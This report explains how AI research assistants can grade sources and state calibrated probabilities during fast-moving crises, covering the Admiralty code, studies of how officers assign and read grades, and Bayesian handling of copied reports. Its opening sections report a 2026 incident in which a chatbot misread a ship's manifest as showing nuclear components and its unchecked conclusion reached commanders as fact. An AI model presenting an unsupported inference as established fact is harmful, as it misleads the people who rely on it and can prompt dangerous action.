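# Source grading and calibrated uncertainty for AI research assistants during fast-moving crises

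## What an AI research assistant has to judge while an event is unfolding

An AI research assistant is a language model that searches for material, reads it and writes an answer with sources. During an explosion, a military strike, a coup or an attack, people ask it questions before anyone has established the facts. Most of what it can find then is unverified reports, statements from governments with a stake in the event, and pictures of unknown origin. Two older disciplines deal with such evidence. Intelligence services grade how far each source can be trusted. Forecasting researchers study calibration, which is how closely the probabilities people state match how often their statements prove true.

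### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an incident that shows how an AI-assisted answer can go wrong in a crisis. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

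Schuler (2026) describes the incident in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an article for the shipping-news site gCaptain. An analyst at US Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and produced the conclusion about nuclear components. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote this conclusion up in the usual format of an intelligence report. The report went out through military channels, and US forces prepared to board. Officials did not discover that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo until they looked harder at the underlying intelligence. They then called the operation off.

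All of this rests on four anonymous sources, and the four do not all vouch for the same things. Menon, in *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China*, separates them for readers of Gulf News, and the breakdown is worth setting out:

| Claim | Support in CNN's account |
|---|---|
| The US military moved towards an operation against the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two sources |
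| Military aircraft were already in the air | Two other sources |
| The intelligence was "entirely false" | One source |
| What the ship was really carrying | CNN could not determine it |
| Whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government system | Unclear |

Official confirmation is missing. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii-based command from which the intelligence came, did not respond to CNN. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), in The Straits Times, reports that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, also had no immediate answer for reporters. A Defense Department official told the Daily Beast that the department does not comment on "specific intelligence reports, alleged operational planning, or ongoing military assessments" (Ornedo, 2026, *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*).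 If the department applies that policy to true and false stories alike, a reader learns almost nothing from the refusal.

Within days three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to examine this and another reported AI failure. Their request does not corroborate the account of the aborted operation, because their letter cites "a public report" of it, in all likelihood CNN's. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish the failures.

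The same goes for the press coverage. An assistant that searched for the incident in late September would have found articles from Singapore, Dubai, Beijing and the American trade press, all based on CNN's four sources. They are not independent reports, which would rest on separate observations. The attribution also changed in the retelling. Schuler and Menon attribute the words "entirely false" to one source, while Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, attributes them to CNN's "sources". Ornedo writes that "officials" found the report entirely false, which makes one anonymous person's judgment look almost like an official finding.

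The outline of the story is probably sound, since four people gave a news organisation compatible accounts. The claim about how close the episode came to war is one person's opinion, and a good answer would distinguish it from the outline.

### Who else asks such questions

The analyst was a professional with access to secret material, but members of the public also ask chatbots about the news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys of how many do. Worldwide, 7% of news consumers, and 15% of those under 25, used a chatbot for news every week. In the United States, about one adult in ten did so at least sometimes. By then 34% of US adults had tried ChatGPT, so even among users, asking for news was still a minority habit.

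These figures all come from 2025, and use was growing fast, so the current numbers are probably higher. Among the Americans who got news this way, roughly half said they had come across information they believed was inaccurate, and about a third found it hard to tell what was true. Those are impressions, so respondents may have missed some errors and mistaken some accurate information for errors.

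### Where an answer can fail

An error can arise in the user's question, the search, the reading of a document, the weighing of sources against each other, or the wording of the finished text.

A question can contain a false assumption. Someone who asks which nuclear components a ship is carrying has assumed that it carries some. Suzgun and colleagues altered details in questions about real news events, much as a person who half-remembers a headline might, and the chatbots they tested did far worse on these than on accurate questions. Accounts of the ship incident give the subject of the analyst's query but not its wording, so whether anything similar happened there is unknown.

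The next step is retrieval, in which the assistant fetches documents to answer from instead of relying on what it learned in training. Answers during a crisis depend almost entirely on this step, because a language model's training data stop at a cutoff date, and an event that began this morning falls after it. With web search off, the chatbots in the same study still correctly answered 51–61% of five-option multiple-choice questions about that day's news, compared with 89–97% with search on. Blind guessing would have scored 20%, so the models were evidently making decent guesses from background knowledge. This is a problem for users, because such a guess can read as fluently as an answer taken from a document. Search can also return the wrong page. Failures to find the right source or the relevant content caused over 70% of the errors in the study.

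The public accounts of the ship point most directly to a problem in how the chatbot read the evidence. It had intelligence about the manifest and got the cargo wrong. A manifest might, for example, list a pump or a valve with dozens of ordinary industrial uses, and a chatbot might infer that the part was for a weapons programme even though the document doesn't say so. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the error more harshly, saying the chatbot simply made up its conclusion. The senators, more cautiously, wrote of a "potential" hallucination, meaning a fluent statement with no basis in the material. Either way, a person who compared the conclusion with the underlying intelligence had a chance of catching the error, and that comparison eventually stopped the operation.

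How an assistant weighs its sources is harder to see from outside. The chatbot merged open-source information and signals intelligence into one conclusion, so a reader could not tell which of the two supported it. Even if the nuclear claim came from a single web page and the intercepts showed only the ship's position, secret intelligence would have seemed to support the whole conclusion.

The report's wording caused much of the damage. Schuler writes that its familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product, and according to The Maritime Executive, commanders treated it as accurate. An officer who receives a finished report doesn't see how it was produced, so if the text omits that a chatbot identified the cargo and that nobody checked, the officer has no reason to ask. CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before, and that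 the military and the intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying what AI tools produce.

### Three kinds of evidence

Suppose an explosion shakes a port city at night and a user asks an assistant what happened. Within the first hour, the assistant's search will probably turn up three kinds of material.

Suppose a resident writes on social media that a missile has hit the fuel depot. This is an unverified report, meaning that nobody apart from its author has checked it. The resident very likely heard a blast, but "missile" and "fuel depot" may be guesses or something a neighbour said.

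The defence ministry announces that it shot down a drone and that falling debris started a small fire. The ministry may hold radar records that no one else has, but it also has a reason to prefer "debris" to "direct hit". An assistant can therefore neither accept this official claim without scrutiny nor dismiss it.

A twenty-second video of a fireball over dark water is an example of open-source imagery, meaning photographs, video and satellite pictures that anyone can obtain. The weak point of such imagery is usually its provenance, the traceable history from its first appearance to the copy in hand. The video may be genuine but have been filmed at another port three years earlier.

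### Reliability, credibility, probability and confidence

Two separate judgements apply to each of these items. Source reliability is how far a source can be trusted, judged mainly by its record. Information credibility is how likely a particular piece of information is to be true, whoever supplied it. The two often differ. A ministry with an excellent record can pass on a field commander's mistake, and a stranger with no record can be an eyewitness to the fire. NATO members record the two judgements separately, as a letter and a number, in a grade called the Admiralty code. In the case of the ship report, the standing of the command that distributed it took the place of a judgement about its central claim, which rested only on a chatbot's unchecked output.

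A second pair of terms applies to the answer as a whole. Probability is how likely the event or claim is, and analytic confidence is how well founded that estimate is. If a coin has come up heads in half of several thousand tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is 50%, and confidence in that figure is high. If the question is whether the port explosion was an attack, and the only evidence is one social media post on each side, an assistant might also answer 50%, but this would mean little more than "no idea yet". One more toss would barely change the estimate for the coin, while a single good photograph of the crater could move the estimate for the port to 90% or 10%. A user deciding whether to act now or wait an hour needs to know both the probability and the confidence behind it.

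Calibration is a property of many claims taken together. An assistant that gives a 70% probability to each of a hundred claims is well calibrated at that level if about seventy prove true, and overconfident if only fifty do. One answer can't show whether an assistant is well calibrated, since about three in ten claims rated at 70% should turn out false.

An assistant may also abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that the evidence does not settle the question. Early in a crisis, that is often the accurate response. But an assistant that always abstains, though it will never mislead anyone, won't help a person who has to decide whether to leave the city.

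### Why an unfolding event is harder than a settled one

Few people have firsthand knowledge of an event as it unfolds. In the case of the ship, only the crew and whoever loaded it could have looked at the cargo. Everyone else, including the analyst, was relying on records and intercepts. Millions of people can repeat a claim within an hour, but this doesn't increase the number who saw what happened.

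The facts also change as an event unfolds. Suzgun and colleagues describe early reporting on emerging events as incomplete and subject to change as new facts surface, so a model has to evaluate sources of uncertain quality and reconcile accounts that may conflict. A death toll that was correct at nine can be wrong by noon without anyone having made a mistake, so an answer that doesn't state its time is defective. People also make decisions before the facts settle, and aircraft were already in the air by the time officials found the error about the ship.

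The first people to comment on an event usually have an interest in how it is reported. Governments and armed groups have press offices and often hold information that nobody else has. Their interest does not make their statements false. Feng's article about American forces nearly boarding a Chinese ship ran in the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper with an obvious stake in the story, and it uses the incident to argue for cooperation between China and the United States on AI safety. But it also includes sound advice from Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who recommends the traditional intelligence practice of checking information against multiple sources.

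Finally, nobody can grade an answer about last night's explosion until investigators have done their work, and sometimes they never finish. Months after the ship incident, CNN still could not say what the cargo had been. Even careful tests of AI on fresh news have to work around this. Suzgun and colleagues took their correct answers from BBC articles published the same day, so a chatbot scored a point for matching what the BBC was reporting at the time. This makes little difference for a quotation or a place name. It could matter a great deal for the cause of an explosion, because a chatbot that repeated an early mistake in the coverage would have received full marks.

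## Grading sources and information separately: the Admiralty code

The Admiralty code grades the source with a letter and the information with a number, so B2 marks a probably true report from a usually reliable source. The Naval Intelligence Division of the British Admiralty developed the system during the Second World War, the US Army had adopted it by 1951, and NATO doctrine still prescribes it. Under STANAG 2022, NATO's standard for intelligence reports, officers should where possible grade each item in a report, not only the report as a whole.

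The table below shortens the definitions in that standard. *Current Approaches to Automated Information Evaluation*, by Ulicny, Matheus and colleagues, gives them in full. The "target" is the person, force or place the officers are watching.

| Grade | Label | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | A tried and trusted source that officers can depend on |
| B | Usually reliable | Past use succeeded, but some doubt remains in particular cases |
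| C | Fairly reliable | Occasional past use supports some confidence |
| D | Not usually reliable | The source has proved unreliable more often than not |
| E | Unreliable | Past use showed that the source deserves no confidence |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | Nobody has used the source before |
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | The item certainly has a different origin from existing information on the subject |
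| 2 | Probably true | Independence is uncertain, but earlier reports make the item likely enough |
| 3 | Possibly true | Too little confirmation, but no conflict with the target's known behaviour |
| 4 | Doubtful | The item tends to conflict with the target's known behaviour |
| 5 | Improbable | The item flatly contradicts earlier reports, or conflicts sharply with known behaviour |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | There is nothing to compare the item with |

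Often one person assigns a grade and another uses it. An officer in contact with a source might grade a report A3, meaning that the source is "completely reliable" and the information "possibly true". An analyst who has never met the source then decides how much weight to give that grade, usually without seeing how the officer arrived at it. Mistakes can therefore occur both when the officer chooses the grade and when the analyst interprets it.

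*A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024) quotes two further rules from doctrine. Officers must judge reliability and credibility independently, and they must always show which parts of a report are fact and which are interpretation. The second rule applies directly to the case of the Chinese ship, where a chatbot's interpretation of the manifest reached commanders as if it were fact.

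### Grading three items from the port explosion

Take again the explosion in a port city at night. A resident posts one sentence saying that there was a loud blast and that a missile has hit the fuel depot. A careful grader would grade the two claims separately. Both get the letter F because the resident has no track record. The blast is graded F1 because hundreds of people in other districts heard it themselves, and the missile is graded F6 if nothing else is yet known about the cause.

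The defence ministry then announces that it shot down a drone and that debris started a small fire. Suppose the ministry gets a B because its past announcements about attacks have mostly held up, and drones have approached the port twice this month. The drone claim fits that pattern, so B3 is reasonable. But if a ship's captain has already radioed that three tanks are burning, the ministry's claim of a "small fire" contradicts an earlier report and so fits the definition of 5. Had the ministry spoken first, the captain's message would have got the 5. Favouring whichever report arrived first is a poor rule for the first hour of a crisis, when the earlier report has had no more checking than the later one.

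Last, an established news agency reports that drone debris caused the fire, citing the ministry. The agency deserves an A for quoting people accurately, but that doesn't make the ministry's claims reliable. The grader would be wrong to raise the drone claim from 3 to 1, since the agency is only repeating the ministry. For the same reason, the many articles that retold CNN's account of the Chinese ship could not have earned a 1. The grade allows only one letter, but the claim came from the ministry through the agency. The least misleading choice is to grade the ministry's claim B3 and note that the agency relayed it.

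*Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) notes in its version of the scale that F means only that the source has no reporting history, not necessarily that it can't be trusted. In practice, this distinction is easy to miss because F comes last on a list that otherwise runs from good to bad.

The bigger problem is how many sources get an F. Ulicny and colleagues point out that the standard suits a fairly small set of sources whose records officers can track over time, with new sources supplying little of the material. On an open network, new sources may supply most of it. If every item is F6, they note, nobody can infer anything from the collection. They also think it unreasonable to treat all new sources as equally suspect, because people routinely estimate a stranger's reliability indirectly. The standard gives the same F to an account opened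 ten minutes ago and to a resident whose older posts show the same harbour from the same balcony.

Before an assistant grades any source it finds on the web, a search engine has already ranked the results using its own measures of quality. Google's PageRank, for example, scores a page by the links that lead to it. Ulicny and colleagues contrast CNN and Wikipedia, which score 9 on a ten-point scale, with an obscure blog post, which scores very low. These scores are a reasonable proxy for reputation, but they can place a first-time witness far below a dozen outlets repeating one another. An assistant that reads only the top results may therefore miss the only account from someone who was there.

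The letter for such a witness stays at F for the whole crisis, because six hours is too short to build a track record. The number can improve as soon as a second, independent report comes in. Early in a crisis, the number therefore provides most of the code's useful information about new sources.

### How officers assign the grades

Baker, McKendry and Mace counted the grades that US Army intelligence personnel assigned to spot reports, short messages from the field, during exercises in the 1960s. Fewer than half of the reports carried a grade. In 608 of the 695 joint grades, or 87%, the letter and the number held the same rank, as in A1, B2, C3 and so on down to F6. Icard reports that B2 alone accounted for 518 of the 695, about 75%, and that the graders never used 21 of the 36 possible combinations.

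The clustering doesn't prove that the graders were careless, because reliable sources mostly send true reports. When there is no other evidence on a claim, the source's record is the best available guide to whether it is true, so the number ought to follow the letter. The harm comes when the next reader takes the B and the 2 as two reasons to believe the report, although the officer had only one. Work from 1978 by Miron, Patten and Halpin suggests that graders use the source to judge the information, but not the reverse.

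In a follow-up, Baker and Mace had officers on an intelligence course grade reports for which the school had an official answer. The officers differed from the school on the letter, which grades the source's reliability, about 15% of the time, and on the number, which grades the information's credibility, about 49% of the time. Baker and Mace also gave officers a flow diagram of simple questions meant to lead to the right grade, but it did not improve their grading.

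### How readers interpret them

That is unfortunate, because readers rely more on the number than on the letter. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, tested 37 army captains who were near the end of a military intelligence course. In one task, which they did twice, two weeks apart, the captains learned that an enemy was certain to attack either camp X or camp Y. They had one report naming each camp, and they knew only the reports' grades. In all 100 pairs, one report had the better letter and the other had the better number, such as A3 and C1. The captains chose the report with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. Only one captain favoured the better letter in most choices in both sessions.

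In another task they put a probability on an attack reported under each of the 25 combinations of A to E with 1 to 5. Nine of the averages show the pattern:

| Source | Information 1 | Information 3 | Information 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 74% | 38% |
| C | 87% | 60% | 25% |
| E | 75% | 40% | 14% |

One step down in the number lowered readers' belief in a report by about 15 percentage points, and one step down in the letter lowered it by about 7. Belief averaged 18% for a report graded E with no number, but 75% for one graded E1. The higher figure is reasonable if the 1 is right, because a source's record of lying matters little once others have independently confirmed the report. But graders in Baker and Mace's test often got the number wrong, and a mistaken 1 would move a reader from near-dismissal to fairly strong belief.

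The captains largely agreed on the order of the 25 grades. The average rank correlation between pairs of captains was 0.89, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But they disagreed widely on what each grade meant. They assigned probabilities from 40% to 80% to both "fairly reliable" and "possibly true". People's interpretations of verbal probability terms in general vary in a similar way. One captain could therefore send a C3 meaning "I rather doubt it" to another who would read it as "very likely".

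Individual captains were also inconsistent. Someone who prefers A3 to C1 when choosing between camps should also give A3 the higher probability. In about a third of cases, the two answers either contradicted each other or were inconclusive because the probabilities were equal, and the vast majority of the captains were inconsistent at least some of the time. These results may overstate how well officers in general use the scales, because Samet had excluded 12 of the 49 who attended both sessions for incoherent patterns of answers. But 16 of the remaining 37 had never used the scales before the course, so they had little experience with them.

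In two experiments, Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu (2023) asked 57 intelligence analysts how likely information with a given grade was to be accurate, and later asked them again. Their answers changed less when the letter and number agreed, as in A1 or E5, than when they conflicted, as in A5 or E1. The natural explanation was that people struggle to combine conflicting cues. If so, the independent grading that doctrine prescribes would have a drawback, because it produces the mixed grades that readers find hardest to interpret.

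That finding has since weakened. Later experiments tested 74 analysts (52 Canadian and 22 British) and 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Each person used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate six grades for accuracy, informativeness, trustworthiness and likelihood of use, then rated them again on all of these except trustworthiness. Researchers repeated the work because the 2023 measure of error was flawed. It tends to be smaller when a pair of answers lies near either end of the scale. A1 and E5 attract such answers, so part of their apparent stability could have come from the measure itself.

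The pattern changed under a new measure. Among the analysts, judgments were most stable for partly mismatched grades such as A3 and C1, and least stable for perfectly matched ones. Rescoring the 2023 data gave a similar order, with average errors of 0.20 for partly mismatched grades, 0.23 for sharply conflicting ones and 0.30 for matched ones. But the new measure slightly over-penalizes answers near the ends of the scale, so this reversal also calls for caution.

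A better comparison uses only grades that all attract middling answers, such as C3, whose two ratings match, and A5 and E1, whose ratings conflict. In the 2023 data, the error was 0.16 for C3, 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1. Only the gap between C3 and E1 was statistically significant, in a sample of about fifty people. Conflicting grades may well make judgments less reliable, but the evidence is too weak to justify stopping graders from using them.

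In the same experiments, when analysts were asked how trustworthy a piece of information was, they gave more weight to the letter, which grades the source, even though the question was about the information. When asked how likely the information was to be accurate, they rated E1 above A5, and in the other pairs neither the letter nor the number clearly carried more weight. Members of the public responded in much the same way, so training seems to have made little difference. Anyone asking a person or a language model for an assessment should ask "how likely is this to be true?" rather than how trustworthy it is, because "trustworthy" can lead them to assess the source instead.

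These later analysts favored the number over the letter less strongly than Samet's captains did. This may be partly because the captains had a concrete event to picture. The label had also changed. In 1975 a 1 meant "confirmed by other sources", but the newer wording, "completely credible", does not indicate that anyone else has reported the same thing.

### Objections to the code

Irwin and Mandel (2019) criticise the system for vague terms, for treating reliability as a fixed trait of a source, and for making graders separate two judgments that depend on each other. The official definitions illustrate the first problem, since they disagree with one another. A source that has been right 60% of the time can't be a D under STANAG 2022, where a D has proved unreliable more often than not. The same source is a D under JC3IEDM, a military standard for exchanging data, which defines "not usually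 reliable" as less than 70% accurate over time. The definitions of a 4 also differ. In STANAG 2022 it marks an item that tends to conflict with what is known, while in the version that Icard reproduces it marks a possible item on which there is no other information. A brand-new claim would therefore be a 6 under STANAG 2022 and a 4 under the version in Icard.

The number scale also mixes two kinds of statement. Grades 2 to 5 describe how plausible an item is, while grade 1, as STANAG 2022 defines it, describes where the item came from. Samet asked what should happen when a few sources confirm each other about something highly improbable. Under the STANAG definition, that item gets a 1, and a reader will think it more than 90% likely to be true.

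Reliability varies with the subject. The defence ministry in the port example may be accurate about whether an attack took place but evasive about the damage, yet it gets one letter for both. Samet suggested keeping separate records for different categories of information from the same source, which would help with ministries and agencies that an assistant encounters every week. Some versions of the scale also combine authenticity, trustworthiness and competence in a single letter. An honest resident who can't tell a missile from a gas explosion might therefore get the same C as a resident who is a former artillery officer with a political motive to lie, though a reader would want to treat them very differently.

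Only 10 of Samet's 37 captains answered as if the letter grade for a report's source were unrelated to the number grade for its information, and 24 said they couldn't truly make the two judgments separately. Their view was logical. A source's record is evidence about its next report, so training can't make the two grades statistically independent.

### Why keep the grades apart

The rule makes more sense as a discipline for the grader than as a theory about sources. To choose the number, a grader has to ask what supports this particular claim besides the source's name. In the report on the Chinese ship, the military command's letter grade would surely have been high, but the number for the nuclear claim should have been 6. A combined mark of "high confidence" would have hidden that difference, while an A6 might have prompted an officer to check the manifest before the aircraft took off.

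Separate grades also make correction easier. If a source turns out to have been inventing its reports, analysts can find every judgment that relied on its reliability letter and reconsider it. If the grader had combined the source's reliability and the information's credibility into a single figure, later analysts could not separate them.

This argument assumes the system works as intended, but the graders in Baker's exercise mostly used the letter and number to record a single judgment. None of the experiments above compared decisions by people who saw separate grades with decisions by people who saw one grade. We can therefore reasonably hope, but don't know, that separate grades keep readers from believing a weak report because they trust its source.

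### Alternatives

Samet wanted to replace the two characters with a single probability that the report is true, based on all the available evidence, including the source's record, other reports and the circumstances. Organisations would still keep reliability records, but mainly for managing their sources and as a fallback when nothing else is known. Of the 37 captains, 21 favoured a single scale of some kind. The great advantage of using probabilities is that someone can check the graders' calibration afterwards, which is impossible with B2 until someone decides what B2 means. Samet expected "formidable problems" in getting graders to assign well-calibrated figures. Analysts could also double count evidence. If a grader raises report X to 80% because of report Y, the next analyst may count Y again when combining the two.

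Under US Intelligence Community Directive 206, which covers the sourcing of finished analysis, analysts cite the reporting they used and describe, in a phrase or one or two sentences, what affects its quality, such as the source's access to the information, motives and possible bias. They may also summarise the strengths and weaknesses of the sources taken together. For the resident in the port, a description might read: "lives about two kilometres from the depot, no earlier reporting, heard the blast but did not see what caused it." This tells a reader far more than F6 does, but descriptions are longer than codes and hard to sort, compare or score by the thousand.

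Police forces in England and Wales use the 3x5x2 system, which grades sources as reliable, untested or not reliable. It replaced a system with five source grades. A second character, from A to E, grades the information as known directly to the source, known indirectly but corroborated, known indirectly, not known, or suspected to be false. The last character determines who may see the report. For breaking news, 3x5x2 improves on the Admiralty code because "untested" sits in the middle of the source scale rather than at the bottom. It also distinguishes a resident who saw the missile from one who heard about it from a neighbour, which the Admiralty grades do not.

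| System | What the reader receives | A first-time eyewitness appears as | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admiralty code | A letter and a number | F, with any number | All newcomers look alike |
| Single probability | One figure | A figure that allows for the missing record | The reader can't see what it rests on |
| Directive 206 | A written description | Where the person was and what they saw | Long, and hard to score |
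| 3x5x2 | Grades for source, knowledge and sharing | Untested, known directly | Only three levels for the source |

Another option is to keep the letter and number but have a program interpret them. Icard proposes a formal logic in which the number sets a message's initial plausibility and the letter then raises or lowers it, in line with evidence that officers treat the number as primary. Because graders tend to use three broad levels on each scale rather than six, Icard also shows how to sort messages into nine types, by whether the source is honest, imprecise or dishonest and whether the content is true, indeterminate or false. Such a program would interpret A3 the same way every time, unlike Samet's captains, but it could not correct a number that the officer had assigned wrongly.

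Language models can assign the grades too, but measuring how often they agree with human graders would be a weak test. By Baker's figures, a model that graded every report B2 would have matched the officers in that exercise about three times in four. High agreement on the number would also mean little because trained officers missed the official answer half the time. It would be more informative to have the model grade several hundred reports from past crises, with the outcomes hidden, and then count how many of the 2s and how many of the 4s turned out to be true.

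## Combining several reports into one probability

A grade such as B3 describes one report. During a crisis, an assistant usually finds several reports of the same event, and the user wants one probability that the event happened. The standard way to combine the reports is Bayes' rule, which specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a probability.

### Bayes' rule in odds

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is 0.2 divided by 0.8, or odds of 0.25. Each report then takes one multiplication:

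> odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a post reports an explosion at a port. Before reading it, the assistant put the chance of an explosion that night at 20% (the prior), perhaps because drones had been flying near the port all week. Suppose also that sources of this kind report a real explosion with probability 0.8 and report one that never happened with probability 0.2, for instance because they mistook thunder for a blast. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so each independent report multiplies the odds by 4. The first report raises the odds from 0.25 to 1 (a probability of 50%), the second to 4 (80%), and the third to 16 (about 94%).

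The 0.8 is the chance of a report given an explosion, which people often mistake for the chance of an explosion given a report. After one report, the latter is only 50% here. The strength of a report depends on the ratio between the chance of getting it if there was an explosion and the chance if there wasn't, not on the size of either figure. A resident who posts about 8% of the time when there is an explosion and 2% of the time when there isn't also has a ratio of 4, so that resident's post is as strong as evidence as anyone else's.

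Multiplying the ratios is valid only if, for someone who already knew whether the port had exploded, hearing one report would not make the next more predictable. Copying violates this condition, and honest error can too. If a fighter jet broke the sound barrier over the port, three residents who have never met may all report an explosion.

When a question has several possible answers, the weight of a source's report depends on which wrong answers the source tends to give, as well as how often it is wrong. Kawada and Kellis (2026) derive the general formula in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*. Suppose there are five possible causes of an explosion, and the defence ministry names the right one 80% of the time. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the other four, it blames falling debris 5% of the time when debris is not the cause. A statement blaming debris then favours debris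 over any rival cause by 16 to 1. If the ministry instead blames debris every time it is wrong, the same statement favours debris by only 4 to 1.

An assistant should do these calculations in code. Kawada and Kellis found that, on arithmetic problems, language models gave their prior beliefs only 0.20 to 0.65 times the weight that Bayes' rule requires. At a weight of 0.4, the assistant would treat its 20% prior as if it were about 36%, and a single post would raise its estimate to 70% instead of 50%.

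### Copies and circular reporting

Suppose instead that the second and third posts repeat the first. Once the first post existed, they would have appeared whether or not there had been an explosion, so each has a ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 50%. Three posts can therefore justify 94% or 50%, depending on whether the later two repeat the first.

Usually the assistant doesn't know whether later reports are copies. Suppose each has an even chance of being one. If the explosion happened, a later report mentions it with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If it didn't, the probability is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The likelihood ratio for each later report falls from 4 to 1.5, and three reports give odds of 0.25 × 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or about 69%. It would take eight such reports to match three that the assistant knew to be independent.

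Copying is common in the news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) used a near-duplicate detection program on 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and matched 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share must be higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and many articles' copies were missing from it. Two articles making the same claim about the same explosion are presumably much more likely than that to share an origin.

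The researchers also sorted 150 of the detected pairs by why their text matched. An AI assistant drafted the labels, and two of the researchers partly checked them. In 52 pairs both outlets ran the same news-agency story, in 40 they had the same owner, in 22 one had licensed the text, and in 8 both had reproduced a press release. One pair came from an aggregator. The other 27 were false matches on standard text such as login pages.

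In circular reporting, others repeat a source's claim, and the repetition then looks like confirmation to the original source. For example, a resident posts that a missile has hit the depot. The ministry says it is looking into "reports of a missile", and a news agency quotes the ministry. The resident then shares the agency's story as proof that the post was right. An assistant may find the post, the statement and the story, but all three trace back to one person's guess. Assistants can also create such loops themselves if a user publishes an answer and a later search returns it as a source.

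### Tracing reports to their origin

The remedy is to trace each report back to someone who observed something, and then count origins instead of publications. Agency credits, quoted posts, common ownership and publication times reveal many links between reports, and shared mistakes reveal others. Two articles may give the same street name because both are right, but if both misspell it in the same odd way, one probably copied the other or both used the same text.

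*From Unreliable Sources*, a Bayesian critique of intelligence methods, recommends drawing these paths as a tree and estimating how much of the original information survives each link. If a witness's account preserves half of what there was to know and a reporter passes on 90% of that, 45% reaches the reader. The essay also distinguishes being prompted by another report from taking information from it. A resident who sees a neighbour's post, looks out of the window and describes the view is an independent source, even though they would not have posted otherwise.

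Software can do part of this work, but the simplest kind fails on reworded text. Metales and colleagues used a detector that recognised 92% of reprints that had lost their credit line and final paragraphs, but none of the 600 versions that three language models had reworded. A second test checks for people, places and organisations that the earlier article doesn't mention. It separated the reworded copies from independent reports almost perfectly, but it caught only 17% of real articles derived from a shared source.

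Even imperfect tracing helps. Language models tend to accept a claim more readily when it is repeated, and keeping only one report from each chain of copies reduces this effect. In a test with false claims inserted into real articles, this cut the share of false claims that the model phi4 accepted from 57–67% to 9% for plain copies and 14% for rewrites. It also lowered the share of true claims phi4 accepted by 2.4 percentage points. When the rewrites contained invented details, phi4 still accepted 34% of the false claims.

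Agreement on details is much stronger evidence than agreement on a bare fact. *From Unreliable Sources* gives an example in which two people who say they can't remember a seven-digit number are each asked to guess it, and both give the same one. The chance of that is one in ten million, so they almost certainly got the number from somewhere. With a yes-or-no question, seven people would all have to guess yes before the chance of a coincidence fell below 1%. On a stormy night, three people might independently mistake thunder for an explosion and post about it. But if three posts each describe a green flash above the third tank, coincidence is not a plausible explanation, and the assistant has to find out whether the posters all saw the flash or read one another's posts.

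Each extra detail from a single source, by contrast, should make a story less probable, because more things have to be true at once. An Iraqi defector to Germany, code-named Curveball, described mobile weapons laboratories so vividly that the German and American services believed him, though nobody else had independently reported them. Much of the other human reporting on Iraqi weapons came from opposition groups who wanted an invasion. People with the same motive can tell the same story without having copied it or seen anything, and the essay argues that tracing the reports would probably have led to political organisations in the West.

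### When silence is evidence

The absence of a report has a likelihood ratio too. Suppose the assistant knows of a fourth source like the other three, a night watchman who is awake and online but has posted nothing. He stays silent with probability 0.2 if there was an explosion and 0.8 if there wasn't, so his silence has a likelihood ratio of one quarter. After three independent reports the odds of an explosion were 16 to 1, and his silence lowers them to 4 to 1, which reduces the probability from 94% to 80%. But if an explosion would also have cut off his power, he is about as likely to be silent either way, so his silence barely changes the odds.

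Silent sources are easy to forget because a search for "explosion at the port" returns people who reported one and omits those who heard nothing. If only three of six comparable sources posted, the three silences exactly cancel the three reports and the probability returns to 20%. An assistant can avoid overlooking silent sources by listing, before it searches, those that should have posted by now if the explosion were real.

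A lack of reports may also only mean that the search was poor. Failures to find the right page or passage caused most of the chatbot errors that Suzgun and colleagues counted. A lack of reports is more informative when an event must leave traces that someone is watching for. *From Unreliable Sources* describes two agents who report purchases of aluminium tubes, which fit both rockets and nuclear centrifuges. A nuclear programme also needs buildings and staff, so satellite pictures that show no sign of them make rockets more likely.

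### When nobody knows how reliable the source is

So far each source has had a known ratio. Most people who post during a crisis have no track record, so the assistant has to judge the claim and the person together. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple model for this, in which a source is either reliable and always right, or a randomiser that makes the claim at a fixed rate whether or not it is true. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares this model with a rival.

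Take the resident's claim that a missile hit the port. Let its prior be 5%, the chance that the resident is reliable 60%, and the random reporting rate 0.3. The probability of the post is then:

- if the claim is true, 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72
- if the claim is false, 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12

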